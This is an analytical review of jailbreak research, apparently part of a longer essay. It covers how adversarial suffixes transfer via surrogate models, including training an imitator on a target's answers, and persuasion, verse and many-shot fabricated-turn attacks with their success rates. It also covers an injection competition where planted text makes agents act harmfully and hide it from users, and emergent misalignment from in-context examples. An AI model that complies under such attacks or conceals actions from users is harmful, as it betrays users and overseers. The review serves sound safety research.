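The low rates on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may mean that these models have become harder to attack with suffixes, or that a small Qwen model is a poor surrogate for them. Someone with a better surrogate might succeed much more often.

### Refusal signals and similar requests

The most detailed work on why some suffixes transfer is by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. It relies on a model's refusal direction. To find it, they average a model's internal activity over a set of harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding this direction to the model's activity makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes refusals of harmful ones less likely. With v for the refusal direction and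 a(x) for the model's activity at the end of the input x, they define the push of a suffix s on a request r as

push = a(r) · v − a(r + s) · v

A large push means that the suffix has greatly weakened the refusal signal.

The researchers generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on four open models of up to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they tested every suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't made for, which gave 990,000 pairs. Each additional standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success by 3.6 on Llama 3.2, where the effect was weakest, and by 35 on Llama 2.

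Similarity between requests, such as both being about malware, mattered much less. When the researchers measured similarity of meaning with a separate language tool, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds that a suffix made for one request would work on the other by only 1.04 to 1.25. When they used each model's own internal representations instead, the largest of these effects rose to 1.9. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

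To test whether the push helps suffixes succeed, Ball and colleagues changed the search on Llama 3.2 to also reward a larger push. The share of request and suffix pairs that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but fell below 1% when this reward was weighted too heavily. This is some evidence that the push contributes to success, although the gain is small.

The main result is somewhat circular. The refusal direction partly measures whether the model is about to refuse, so we would expect a suffix that weakens that signal to work. The finding is still useful because it locates the effect inside the model and is evidence against the idea that suffixes exploit the topic of a request. It doesn't explain why a string that weakens the signal in one model would also weaken it in another.

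The evidence here on how well suffixes transfer between models is limited. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked fairly often on a Qwen model, but suffixes built on Qwen hardly ever worked on Llama 3.2, which had stronger safety training. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* shows a similar asymmetry. Its suffixes built on Llama 2 succeeded only 9% of the time on Llama 2, about half as often as on GPT-4. Suffixes may transfer better when they are built on a model that is harder to attack.

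### Near copies

If two models learned from much the same text and went through much the same safety training, they may share weaknesses, and practising on one could amount to practising on the other. Let A mean that a suffix works on the surrogate and B that it works on the target. An attacker who keeps only suffixes that work on the surrogate has a first-attempt rate of

P(B | A)

on the target. If the surrogate is an exact copy, this equals 1, and each candidate scored on it is as good as a try on a freshly reset target. If the two models have nothing in common, it equals P(B), the rate for a string that nobody selected, and the search was wasted.

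Zou and colleagues suspected that Vicuna, because it was trained on ChatGPT's answers, was close to a copy of GPT-3.5 in the ways that matter for transferring attacks. They suggested testing this by training similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether attacks then transferred better to those models.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied three pairs of open models. In each pair, they trained one model (the imitator) on the other's (the original's) answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, without sending the original any harmful requests. After training, the two models represented harmless prompts more similarly, and adversarial suffixes built on the imitator worked better on the original than suffixes built on the imitator before this training. An attacker can therefore make a better surrogate without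 sending the target anything its operator would recognise as an attack.

They also compared 20 open models using 33 known jailbreak strategies, most of which aren't suffixes. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity looks more like a sufficient condition than a necessary one.

Other results make the idea of near copies harder to apply. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) measured how often suffixes transferred between open models. Within a model family, transfer correlated strongly with the similarity of internal representations (0.91). Between families the correlation was negative (−0.34), as it was for three other measures of similarity. The paper nevertheless treats shared representations as the cause of transfer, and its defence trains a model to represent harmful requests differently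 from another model. Successful transfers to one defended model, Mistral, fell from 36% to 1.1%. But the training also pushes the model towards refusal, and in most tests it made the defended models harder to attack directly. The drop may therefore be due as much to this added resistance as to the reduced similarity.

A model can be a bad surrogate even for one that is nearly identical to it. *Snare* (2026) describes a small add-on to a model's weights, trained to defend against suffix attacks. Suffixes built on the original model almost never worked on the version with the add-on, or the other way round, although the two shared nearly everything else. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) took malicious prompts designed to be planted in an AI agent's memory, refined them on GPT-5-mini, and tried them on the larger GPT-5. The success rate fell only from 80% to 70% with one type of memory system, but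 from 85% to zero with another. These were readable prompts, not suffixes, but they show how much P(B | A) can vary for the same two models.

A surrogate can stand in for the target only if both models have the particular weakness that the attack uses. General resemblance doesn't guarantee that they do.

### Does practice on a surrogate count as a reset?

GPT-3.5 had no earlier attempts to remember when it was first given the suffix found by searching on Vicuna and Guanaco. Even with a perfect memory of every conversation, it would presumably have complied just as often, because the suffix would still have been new to it. This counts against the reset explanation, which holds that memory of earlier attempts is what protects people.

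A defender can reply that the attacker did use resets, on a model trained on the target's answers. On this view, the attacker is like a fraudster who wants to deceive a careful woman and has access to her identical twin. He tries a story on the twin, wipes the twin's memory and tries another, a quarter of a million times, and then tells the woman the one that worked best. If she believes him, most people would not call her unusually gullible, because they wouldn't expect anyone to withstand that much preparation.

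Both arguments seem right, and they are about different things. The twin example shows that a high first-attempt success rate can result from extensive searching beforehand, so it isn't fair to compare the 47.4% on GPT-3.5 with a person's response to a stranger's first approach. The example doesn't support the claim about memory, because the careful woman's memory was intact throughout. She is normally protected by having no twin for the fraudster to practise on. The closest real equivalent is using a model of human choice to develop ways of influencing people, but such a model isn't a copy of any particular person.

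The reset explanation can account for suffixes only in a broader form, in which models look fragile because attackers can search as long as they like on the target or on a similar enough model. This version fits the GPT-3.5 results well. It can also fit the low rates on GPT-5 if Qwen3-4B is too different from GPT-5 for a search on it to help. The PaLM 2 result is harder to explain, because Google built PaLM 2 separately from ChatGPT, yet suffixes made only on Vicuna still worked on it about a third of the time, though with eight answers per prompt. Zou and colleagues suggest that some transfer may be normal between any models trained on similar text.

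That suggestion could make the broader version too easy to defend, because one can explain any result afterwards by saying that the models were or weren't alike. The claim is testable only if someone measures the similarity before the attack and uses it to predict the result. Angell and colleagues did roughly this with some success for known jailbreaks, but the negative correlations between families in *AnchorRep* are what one would expect if the idea fails for suffixes. For now, the idea is a reasonable account of transfer within a family but a doubtful one elsewhere.

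### Perception or values

An adversarial suffix gives the model no reason to comply, such as an argument, threat or sad story, so one might say that it only exposes a fault in how the model processes text. Similarly, a change too slight for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a picture, and people don't usually take that error as evidence of weak values.

Unlike an image classifier under attack, which gets the picture wrong, the language models that gave way answered the request they had received. Zou and colleagues left the request's wording intact, and the replies were on topic, so the models must at least have understood what it asked for. They could still have failed to register that it was harmful. The refusal direction used by Ball and colleagues can't settle this, because it comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones and so may mix a signal of harmfulness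 with a signal to refuse. But Zhao and colleagues measured the two separately and found that odd strings sometimes weakened refusal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. In those cases, at least, the model doesn't seem to have mistaken a harmful request for a harmless one.

A successful suffix is a case of value fragility, but it is poor evidence about whether models are easier to corrupt than people. Using one is probably closer to giving someone a drug that makes them talk than to bribing them or telling them a clever lie, and we don't usually judge people's honesty by what they say when drugged.

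Some of the suffixes that Zou and colleagues found were partly readable, however. One contained what was roughly an instruction to begin by agreeing, although the search had started from an arbitrary string and was not designed to favor English. They had the impression that such fragments became more common when the search covered more requests and more models. If so, the suffixes most likely to work on a new model may work partly as instructions, which a person could also read and decide whether to follow.

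## Single persuasive messages sent to current models

A persuasive message gives its target a reason to comply, such as a professional purpose or an expert's approval. Unlike most suffixes, it is entirely readable, so an attacker could send the same message to a person.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested single persuasive messages on Anthropic's models and compared them with attacks that keep adapting to the target's replies. Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), which published the first edition on 15 June. That edition covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 (AI4I, *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models*, 2026), and a revised edition added Fable 5.1.

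### Persuasion and tree search on three models

Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from insults to malware. An open model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks. For the persuasion attack, it rewrote each request using a technique such as citing an expert, without seeing the target's replies. For the tree search, it wrote several versions of a request, scored the target's replies, dropped the weakest versions and rewrote the others, for up to three rounds. Five AI judges then read the apparent successes, and an answer counted as harmful only if four of them agreed.

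| Target | One persuasive reframing | Tree search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 8.52% | 35% |
| Fable 5 | 0.42% | 5.02% | 8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 8.75% | 87% |

The ratio is low for Fable 5, where tree search succeeded on 12 times as many requests as persuasion, but it is 87% for Fable 5.1, where tree search succeeded on only 15% more. If models gave way mainly because attackers keep trying, the ratio should be low for all three. For requests about crime and fraud, persuasion did better than tree search on Fable 5.1, with 160 successes to 115. Franco calls persuasion the most effective attack on that model, though tree search was slightly ahead overall. The ratio compares totals, and the two attacks may have succeeded on different requests, so 87% doesn't mean that persuasion would have found 87% of what tree search found.

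The other two attacks were a loop that rewrites one prompt after each refusal and a set of six fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or splitting it into pieces. The disguises are a useful comparison because, like the persuasive messages, they don't adapt to the target's replies. With six attempts per request, the disguises produced 80 successes on Opus 4.8, compared with 235 for persuasion, so the content of the messages evidently mattered more than their number.

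### How many messages one attempt contained

Franco describes persuasion as one-shot, but it may have involved up to five messages per request. The study used HackAgent, the lab's own open-source tool. According to the documentation page *PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts)*, HackAgent by default tries up to five persuasion techniques in turn on each request and stops at the first success. If Franco kept that default, the average success rate per message was about a fifth of the figures in the table, or roughly 1.5% on Fable 5.1 and under 0.1% on Fable 5. Franco counts one persuasion attempt per request, but also counts one per request for tree search, which sends many prompts, so the counts don't show how many persuasion messages were sent.

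With Franco's settings, a single tree search sends at most 3 prompts in the first round, 9 in the second and 12 in the third. HackAgent runs four searches in parallel by default, according to *TAP*, its page on tree search. That would allow up to 12 prompts in the first round and 96 altogether.

About half of the tree-search successes came in the first round, 247 of 477 on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1. These shares are approximate because the totals don't match the final counts of 393 and 685, and the 477 comes from the first edition, when only three judges voted. Franco concludes that most of the danger comes from a small, well-chosen reframing rather than exhaustive search. That seems right about feedback, since the attacker model had no replies to learn from in the first round. But each round included 3 to 12 prompts, so a first-round success doesn't show that a single message was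 enough.

In the first edition's figures for Fable 5, persuasion succeeded on 42 requests (0.54%) and the first round of tree search on 247 (3.2%). If each first-round prompt had been as likely to succeed as a persuasive message, the formula would predict 1.6% for 3 prompts and 6.3% for 12. The actual 3.2% lies between these, so the number of prompts may account for most of the difference on this model, which would fit the reset explanation.

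On Fable 5.1, by contrast, the first round succeeded on fewer requests than persuasion did, 364 against 597. The ready-made techniques may have been better than the tree search's opening prompts, or persuasion may have used five messages and the first round three. Either way, further attempts added little. Even if each message had only a 1.5% chance of success, 24 independent attempts would succeed on about 30% of the requests. Tree search, with a maximum of 24 or more prompts per request, succeeded on fewer than 9%. As in the earlier tests of repeated attempts, when the first few messages failed on a request, the rest usually failed too.

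### Differences between the runs

Persuasion's success rate rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1, possibly in part because the attacker changed. Franco used one Qwen model to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer, slightly smaller one to attack Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should help both methods about equally, but persuasion's successes rose eighteenfold between the two Fable models, while tree search's less than doubled. A stronger attacker also shouldn't succeed less often, yet tree search succeeded on only about half as many child-safety requests on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5.

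These are fair points, but an attacker that writes better may gain most when it has only one attempt, and less when it can rewrite failed messages. Franco therefore stands by the direction of the change but not its size. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

A smaller problem with the 87% is that the attacker model also scored the replies in the tree search on Fable 5.1, while a separate model scored them in the other runs. The judges saw only the replies that the scorer had flagged. If the attacker model missed more successes than the usual scorer would have, the tree-search figure is too low and the ratio is too high.

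The three targets also differed in how often they answered at all. Opus 4.8 gave some response to 91% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76% and Fable 5 to only 56%. Among attempts that got a response, the success rates were:

| Target | Persuasion | Tree search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 3.07% | 10.13% | 30% |
| Fable 5 | 0.69% | 9.74% | 7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.50% | 12.07% | 79% |

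So the ratios change little, but most of Fable 5's advantage under tree search disappears. Some of Fable 5's empty responses may come from classifiers outside the model rather than from its own values. Anthropic expects to block high-risk cybersecurity work on Fable 5, including legitimate work, until the company has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. Such blocking can't explain the difference in persuasion, which is still nearly fourteenfold when only answered attempts count.

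The loop attack results can't be used for the comparison because Franco never ran the attack on Fable 5.1 and ran it only partially on the other two models. It covered 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, where a bug stopped it.

The absolute rates depend heavily on how many of the five judges must agree. For persuasion and tree search together, the rate on Opus 4.8 is 10.4% if one judge's vote is enough, 5.8% if four must agree and 1.4% if all five must. Fable 5 comes out as the most robust of the three models at every threshold, but Opus 4.8 looks worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes suffice. Nobody has checked the judges' verdicts by hand on a large scale, so I put little weight on small differences, such as 7.63% versus 8.75%.

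### Deceived or persuaded

Many of these successes may be cases of deception. Franco found that the attacks worked by supplying a context, such as authorised security testing, and that Fable 5.1 was weakest where a plausible professional reason was available. Its worst subcategory was psychological manipulation, where the two attacks together succeeded 45.6% of the time. A model deceived into treating a request as research on coercion is much like the courier who thinks her parcel holds books.

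Deception doesn't seem to explain all of the harmful answers. Franco read a random sample of the answers Fable 5.1 gave after persuasion that all five judges had confirmed as harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational purpose, then provided what was requested anyway. One reply described the request as amounting to emotional abuse, then listed the tactics as things to recognise. The model had recognised what was wrong with that request, so false beliefs about the user can't fully explain its answer. It may have misjudged the consequences, thinking that a list of warning signs was harmless.

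### Verse and human persuasion principles

The next two studies found higher first-attempt success rates, mostly on models from 2025. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, recast harmful requests as verse and sent each prompt once to 25 models from nine developers. Their 20 hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time. They then had a DeepSeek model convert 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse in one pass, without revisions based on the targets' replies. The success rate was 8.08% for the original requests and 43.07% for the verse.

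The converted requests are better evidence, because selection may explain some of the hand-written poems' success. Both figures are averages over very different models. Verse succeeded 72% of the time on DeepSeek's models and 66% on Google's, but 8.7% on OpenAI's and 5.2% on Anthropic's. On Claude Haiku 4.5, verse succeeded less often than prose (0.6% versus 2.3%).

The grading was also generous in counting compliant engagement with a harmful request as a success, even if the answer contained no usable instructions. Bisconti and colleagues checked their three AI judges against human labels and found strong agreement. They call their rates a probable lower bound, which is odd because they also say that AI judges tend to overstate harm.

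The other study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), tested seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, including authority, scarcity and commitment, on GPT-4o mini. The researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug, and paired each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length and tone. Across the 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

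Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (2025) reports that researchers ran each prompt 1,000 times. Compliance rose from 28.1% to 67.4% for insult requests and from 38.5% to 76.5% for drug requests. When the user claimed that a famous AI researcher had vouched for the model's help, compliance with the lidocaine request rose from 5% to 95%, Fortune reported, so an attacker would rarely need to reset the conversation and try again.

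Newer models resisted persuasion better in a follow-up study. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports on 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering. All the requests concerned regulated drugs and related chemicals. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%, and the models' reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was flattering them.

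The 35.3% is a poor estimate of how often these models comply with harmful requests in general, because Meincke and colleagues used a pilot to choose six substances on which the models neither always refused nor always complied. That is a sensible way to detect an effect, but it leaves out the requests that a model nearly always refuses, which matter most to the reset explanation.

The largest effect in the follow-up, from 47% to 83%, came from commitment, in which the user first gets the model to answer an easier request. Commitment takes two turns, so it isn't a single message. For the other six principles, the average rose from about 34% to about 46%.

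The effect of a persuasive message can be measured by how many plain attempts would match it. If all requests were equally hard and attempts were independent, it would take about seven plain attempts to match verse, and about three to match persuasion on GPT-4o mini. On the three newer models, a second plain attempt would raise compliance from 35% to 58%, which is more than persuasion achieved. Requests differ in difficulty, so the true numbers of attempts are probably higher. But the comparison suggests that on borderline requests to newer models, persuasion may help an attacker little more than repeating the plain request.

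### The injection competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, using planted instructions rather than harmful requests. In most scenarios, the planted text had to make the model take a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer.

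The participants made about 272,000 attempts and submitted 67,634 for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 13% among submissions and 3.2% over all attempts, with the overall rate ranging from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither rate measures first-attempt success, because participants saw the model's response before deciding whether to submit, and the full set of attempts includes later ones that built on earlier ones.

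Dziemian and colleagues then got a cleaner measure by rerunning 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. For a model that an attack hadn't been used on before, the rerun amounts to a first attempt after hidden search. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5.

The figure for Opus 4.5 includes 44 attacks that had already succeeded on it. At least half of these worked again, so they account for at least 22 of its roughly 67 failures. Attacks that came from other models therefore succeeded less than 2% of the time.

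The 44 attacks that had succeeded on Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at rates between 44% and 81%, while none of the attacks that had succeeded on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Participants could reuse a successful attack on other models during the competition, which may inflate the apparent transfer.

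Some attacks could be reused almost unchanged. A group of 63 nearly identical attacks by one participant worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They used a template that presented the situation as a simulation.

### Search stored in a ready-made strategy

Participants in the competition needed about 31 attempts for each success on average, and about 200 on Opus 4.5, which gives a rough idea of how much search a successful attack takes. If an attack that succeeded on Opus 4.5 then works on the first try against another model, that second success still depends partly on the earlier attempts.

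Knowing only an attack's general strategy seems to give much less of the benefit of searching for one that works. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful, planting fake reasoning for the model to adopt, worked 4.3% of the time, and threats and rewards worked 4.0% of the time, compared with an average of 3.2% for all attempts. Most of the benefit must therefore come from the exact wording and from fitting it to the scenario.

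The persuasion attack in the Italian study reuses only general techniques from earlier work, and the attacker model writes a new message for each request. HackAgent's default five techniques are those that worked best, from a list of 40, in a 2024 paper by Zeng and others. The average success rate of the best five can be at most eight times that of the whole list, because the five can't have more successes than all 40 together. If Franco sent one message per request using these five, a technique picked at random from the list would still succeed at least about 1% of the time on Fable 5.1.

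That is a small hidden search compared with the 256,000 candidates tried to find a single suffix. Its results also go out of date. The 2024 paper reported success rates as high as 92% on models of its time, including GPT-4, but techniques from the same list reached at most 7.63% in Franco's study.

Researchers may do more unreported trial and error when choosing a message's wording than when choosing its technique. Meincke and colleagues mention that their results varied when they tried other models and other wordings of each principle. A reader can't tell from a 72% success rate how many other wordings would have done worse.

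But the persuasion principles come from research on people, who in effect served as the surrogate model. Psychologists and salespeople learned which appeals work on people long before anyone tried them on a chatbot. Any unfair advantage this gives an attacker should be at least as large against a person as against a model. Persuasion is therefore a fairer basis than suffixes for comparing people and models, provided that the researchers haven't also tuned the wording on models.

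## Many demonstrations inside one prompt

Many-shot prompting gives the model only examples of an assistant complying, not a reason to comply as a persuasive message would. If the model then answers the real request at the end of the prompt, it has failed on the first attempt, and the attacker may not have had to search for the right wording.

### Learning from examples

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, if the prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will usually supply the French. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) point out in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that in-context learning also helps with summarising, arithmetic and many unfamiliar tasks. Developers therefore want to keep it.

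Chat models also learn to treat text differently depending on whether markers in the prompt label it as the developer's instructions, the user's messages or the assistant's replies. During training, the text under the assistant label is mostly the model's own well-behaved output, whereas a user's message may contain anything. A user who fabricates turns exploits this difference by presenting their own text as the model's earlier replies.

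### Hundreds of fabricated turns

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested the attack mainly on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. They used another model, which had no harmlessness training, to write hundreds of answers to harmful requests. They shuffled the request-answer pairs, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and the target model, and added the request they wanted it to answer. The attack required the developer interface because the ChatGPT and Claude websites didn't let users insert the model's replies.

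Five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently on tasks from insulting the user to producing violent or deceitful content. The success rate on harmful requests was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). About 128 demonstrations were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two open models give the harmful answers to yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy.

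The demonstrations didn't have to cover the topic of the final request. When that request involved deception, demonstrations about discrimination alone failed, but a mixture from every other category worked as well as demonstrations about deception. The model seems to have learned something general from the mixture, perhaps that this assistant answers whatever people ask.

This attack involves far less hidden search than an adversarial suffix. Anil and colleagues put the demonstrations in random order and didn't describe selecting them for their effect on the target. An attacker must still obtain hundreds of harmful answers, but that is preparation rather than trial and error.

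### The intercept and the exponent

To measure the trend, Anil and colleagues read off the probability P that a model gave to a particular harmful answer after n demonstrations. This let them detect changes even when the answer was too unlikely to turn up in a sample. The average followed a power law:

−average of log P = C · n^(−α) + K

The left side is large when the harmful answer is unlikely and falls as it becomes more likely. K is the level the curve approaches as n grows. If K is zero, plotting the left side against n on logarithmic scales gives a straight line with intercept log C and slope −α. The intercept measures how unlikely the harmful answer is when there are few demonstrations, and the exponent α measures how quickly further demonstrations make it more likely. The curve resembles the one for repeated attempts, but here the model answers only once, and n changes the chance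 that this answer is harmful.

Anil and colleagues tracked C and α during two kinds of safety training, one that teaches the model to imitate good replies and one that rewards it for producing them. Both raised C without lowering α. The researchers got the same result when they trained models to give harmless replies to many-shot attacks with up to ten demonstrations.

The formula shows what this means for an attacker. With K at zero, the number of demonstrations needed to bring the left side down to a level L is

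n = (C / L)^(1/α)

If training doubles C, n grows by a factor of 2^(1/α). For illustration, that is a factor of 4 if α is 0.5 and about 1,000 if α is 0.1. Safety training can therefore make the attack impractical on a model that accepts only short prompts. But as long as α stays above zero, some number of demonstrations will be enough. Adding a second jailbreak that makes the model's instructions conflict with each other also raised the success rate at every length tested.

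Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents on many tasks, so they needed fewer demonstrations. They were better at learning from examples in general, including harmful ones.

Ackerman and Panickssery later found that training could reduce the exponent. (Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 paper.) They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended with a proper reply. Half of these attacks used the real role markers and half used imitations. Training flattened the trend on all four test sets and eliminated it on some. After 48 demonstrations of an assistant insulting the user, an AI judge found 4% of the original model's replies appropriate, compared with 100% of the trained model's. The trained model could still learn a harmless task from examples.

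They think their training worked better because it included imitation markers. But they tested only one small model with at most 48 demonstrations. On one set of harmful requests, some of the trend remained, and they projected that the trained model would start to comply at about 256 demonstrations, far more than fit in its context. It is unclear whether such training would work in a large model that accepts prompts hundreds of times longer.

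### Evidence about who is speaking

One explanation for the trend is that the model uses the demonstrations as evidence about which character is speaking. Its training text contains many kinds of speaker, so to predict the next words well, it has to infer which kind produced the words so far. Safety training makes the helpful and harmless assistant by far the most likely character at the start, but each harmful reply in the prompt is evidence for a different one.

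Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a formula. They gave small open models up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers typical of some character, such as a narcissist, then measured how often the next answer also fitted that character. In their model, after N examples,

log odds of the new character = b + γ · N^s

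Here b is the log odds before any examples, γ is the weight of the first example, and s is below 1 because later examples add less. The probability of the new character hardly moves at first, then rises quickly and levels off. The new character becomes the more likely one when N reaches (−b/γ)^(1/s).

Suppose the odds of the bad character start at one in a million and the first example doubles them. If every example counted equally, 20 would make the two characters equally likely. With s at one half, it would take about 400. Safety training that made the bad character a thousand times less likely at the start would raise that number to about 900, which is an improvement, but someone with a long prompt could still include that many.

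The formula predicted behaviour on data held out from the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.98. Bigelow and colleagues also added a signal for the character directly to the models' internal activity. This shifted the S-shaped curve sideways, as a change in b should, and the formula predicted how many examples each strength of signal would require.

This fits the finding that safety training raises the intercept but does not change the exponent. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after safety training and concluded that the training had made harmful behaviour less likely at the start but no harder to learn from examples. In toy models, enough training also weakened the model's knowledge of the unwanted behaviour, though larger models needed more.

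The Bayesian formula's good fit is only weak evidence that models reason this way. In the toy experiments, an ordinary power law and a logistic curve fitted about as well. The Bayesian formula did better mainly at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%.

Some more direct evidence comes from inside models. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small models on sequences of rolls, each from one of a set of biased dice, without labels identifying the die. The models' internal activity behaved like a weighted mixture of patterns, one for each die, and the weights approximated the probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives. They report a similar match in an ordinary chat model on the character task that Bigelow and colleagues used.

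If this account is right, the assistant's good character is something like a confident guess that enough contrary text can overturn. This is close to Leech's claim that models only weakly prefer human values.

### One refusal at the end

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tracked how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B represented a fixed harmful request as they added harmful demonstrations to the prompt. After one demonstration, the request's representation lay among those of other harmful requests. After 2, 4 and 8, it moved steadily towards those of harmless requests, and after 16 it was on the harmless side.

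They interpret this as a temporary form of fine-tuning, in which reading harmful examples has much the same effect as training on them. Their derivation is less convincing than the measurements. It starts by assuming that the examples affect the model's activity as a training step on its weights would, which is most of what it needs to show. The formula also averages over the examples, so it doesn't explain why more of them should push the model further. The drift would fit the evidence account equally well.

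One defence is to add a single example of a harmful request being refused after the user's real request, just before the model replies. On Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the attack's success rate from 63.5% to 4.2%. Putting the same example at the start of the prompt only cut it to 58.0%, and putting it in the middle, to 42.5%. The defence hardly affected the model's scores on ordinary tasks.

Chen and colleagues say that the refusal moves the request's representation back to where it was. That can't be quite right, because these models process text in order, so words placed after the request can affect the reply but not how the model has already represented the request. The result also fits poorly with the simplest version of the evidence account, in which one refusal should count for little against dozens of harmful replies, wherever it appears. Evidently, either recent text counts for more or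 the model treats a final refusal as a sign that the conversation has changed direction.

Position may also help explain an older result. Anil and colleagues tried two defences against a prompt with 205 demonstrations. Without them, the prompt succeeded on 61% of requests about deception. Putting examples of refusals before the prompt reduced this to 54%, while putting plain-language warnings both before and after it reduced it to 2%. They suggest checking whether such warnings make the model less useful in ordinary use. Only the warnings also came after the prompt, so it is hard to tell how much of their advantage was due to their content.

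More demonstrations don't always help the attacker. Chen and colleagues varied the number from 32 to 256, and success on Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations, though their main comparison gives that figure for 32. On Qwen2.5 7B, success rose steadily from 22.0% to 39.5%. Two larger models had lower success rates at 256 demonstrations, 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with about 10% of requests after 32 demonstrations. These rates are well below the 61% for Claude 2.0, though the requests and graders were different.

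### Narrow examples and wider conduct

The attacks described so far try to get an answer to a particular harmful request. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, studied a broader effect called emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour in one narrow area spreads to unrelated questions. Researchers first saw it in models fine-tuned on bad examples, but examples in a prompt can also cause it.

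Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice, all about either finance or extreme sports, followed by a question from a set of 64. In one version, the advice appeared as an assistant's answers to earlier questions, with a space for the next answer. In the other, the same advice appeared as extracts from reference documents. Misaligned answers were more common when the advice appeared as earlier answers, by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for extreme sports. With the documents, they stayed below 1%.

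Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical risk. On the 35 that didn't, the finance demonstrations still produced misaligned answers 28.6% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the documents. When a user asked about loneliness after moving abroad, for example, the model advised them to cut off their social support and either cope alone or fail. People who checked a sample of the answers without knowing which format had produced them found a similar gap.

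This looks more like a change of character than like learning to give bad financial advice, and it took only eight examples. The finance examples had the strongest effect when the prompt contained two to eight of them. With more than that, the effect weakened because Gemini refused more often.

The effect depends heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 also showed it, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 did not. Several small open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, mostly because they refused or became incoherent. All these models can learn from examples in a prompt, so that ability alone doesn't make a model adopt a bad character from them.

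### Whether a demonstration is an attempt

A many-shot prompt counts as one attempt in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k. This arguably understates the attacker's effort, since a prompt with 48 demonstrations contains 49 requests. If every demonstration counted as an attempt, the reset explanation might account for the results after all.

Ackerman and Panickssery's figures allow a rough check. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B replied inappropriately before they gave it extra training, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column applies the formula to the rate without demonstrations, counting each demonstration in the longest prompt as another independent attempt.

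| Test set | No demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | Longest prompt | Predicted for longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 2% | 42% | 96% (48) | 63% |
| Harmful requests, first set | 5% | 4% | 44% (48) | 92% |
| Harmful requests, second set | 1% | 6% | 29% (48) | 39% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 1% | 3% | 21% (28) | 25% |

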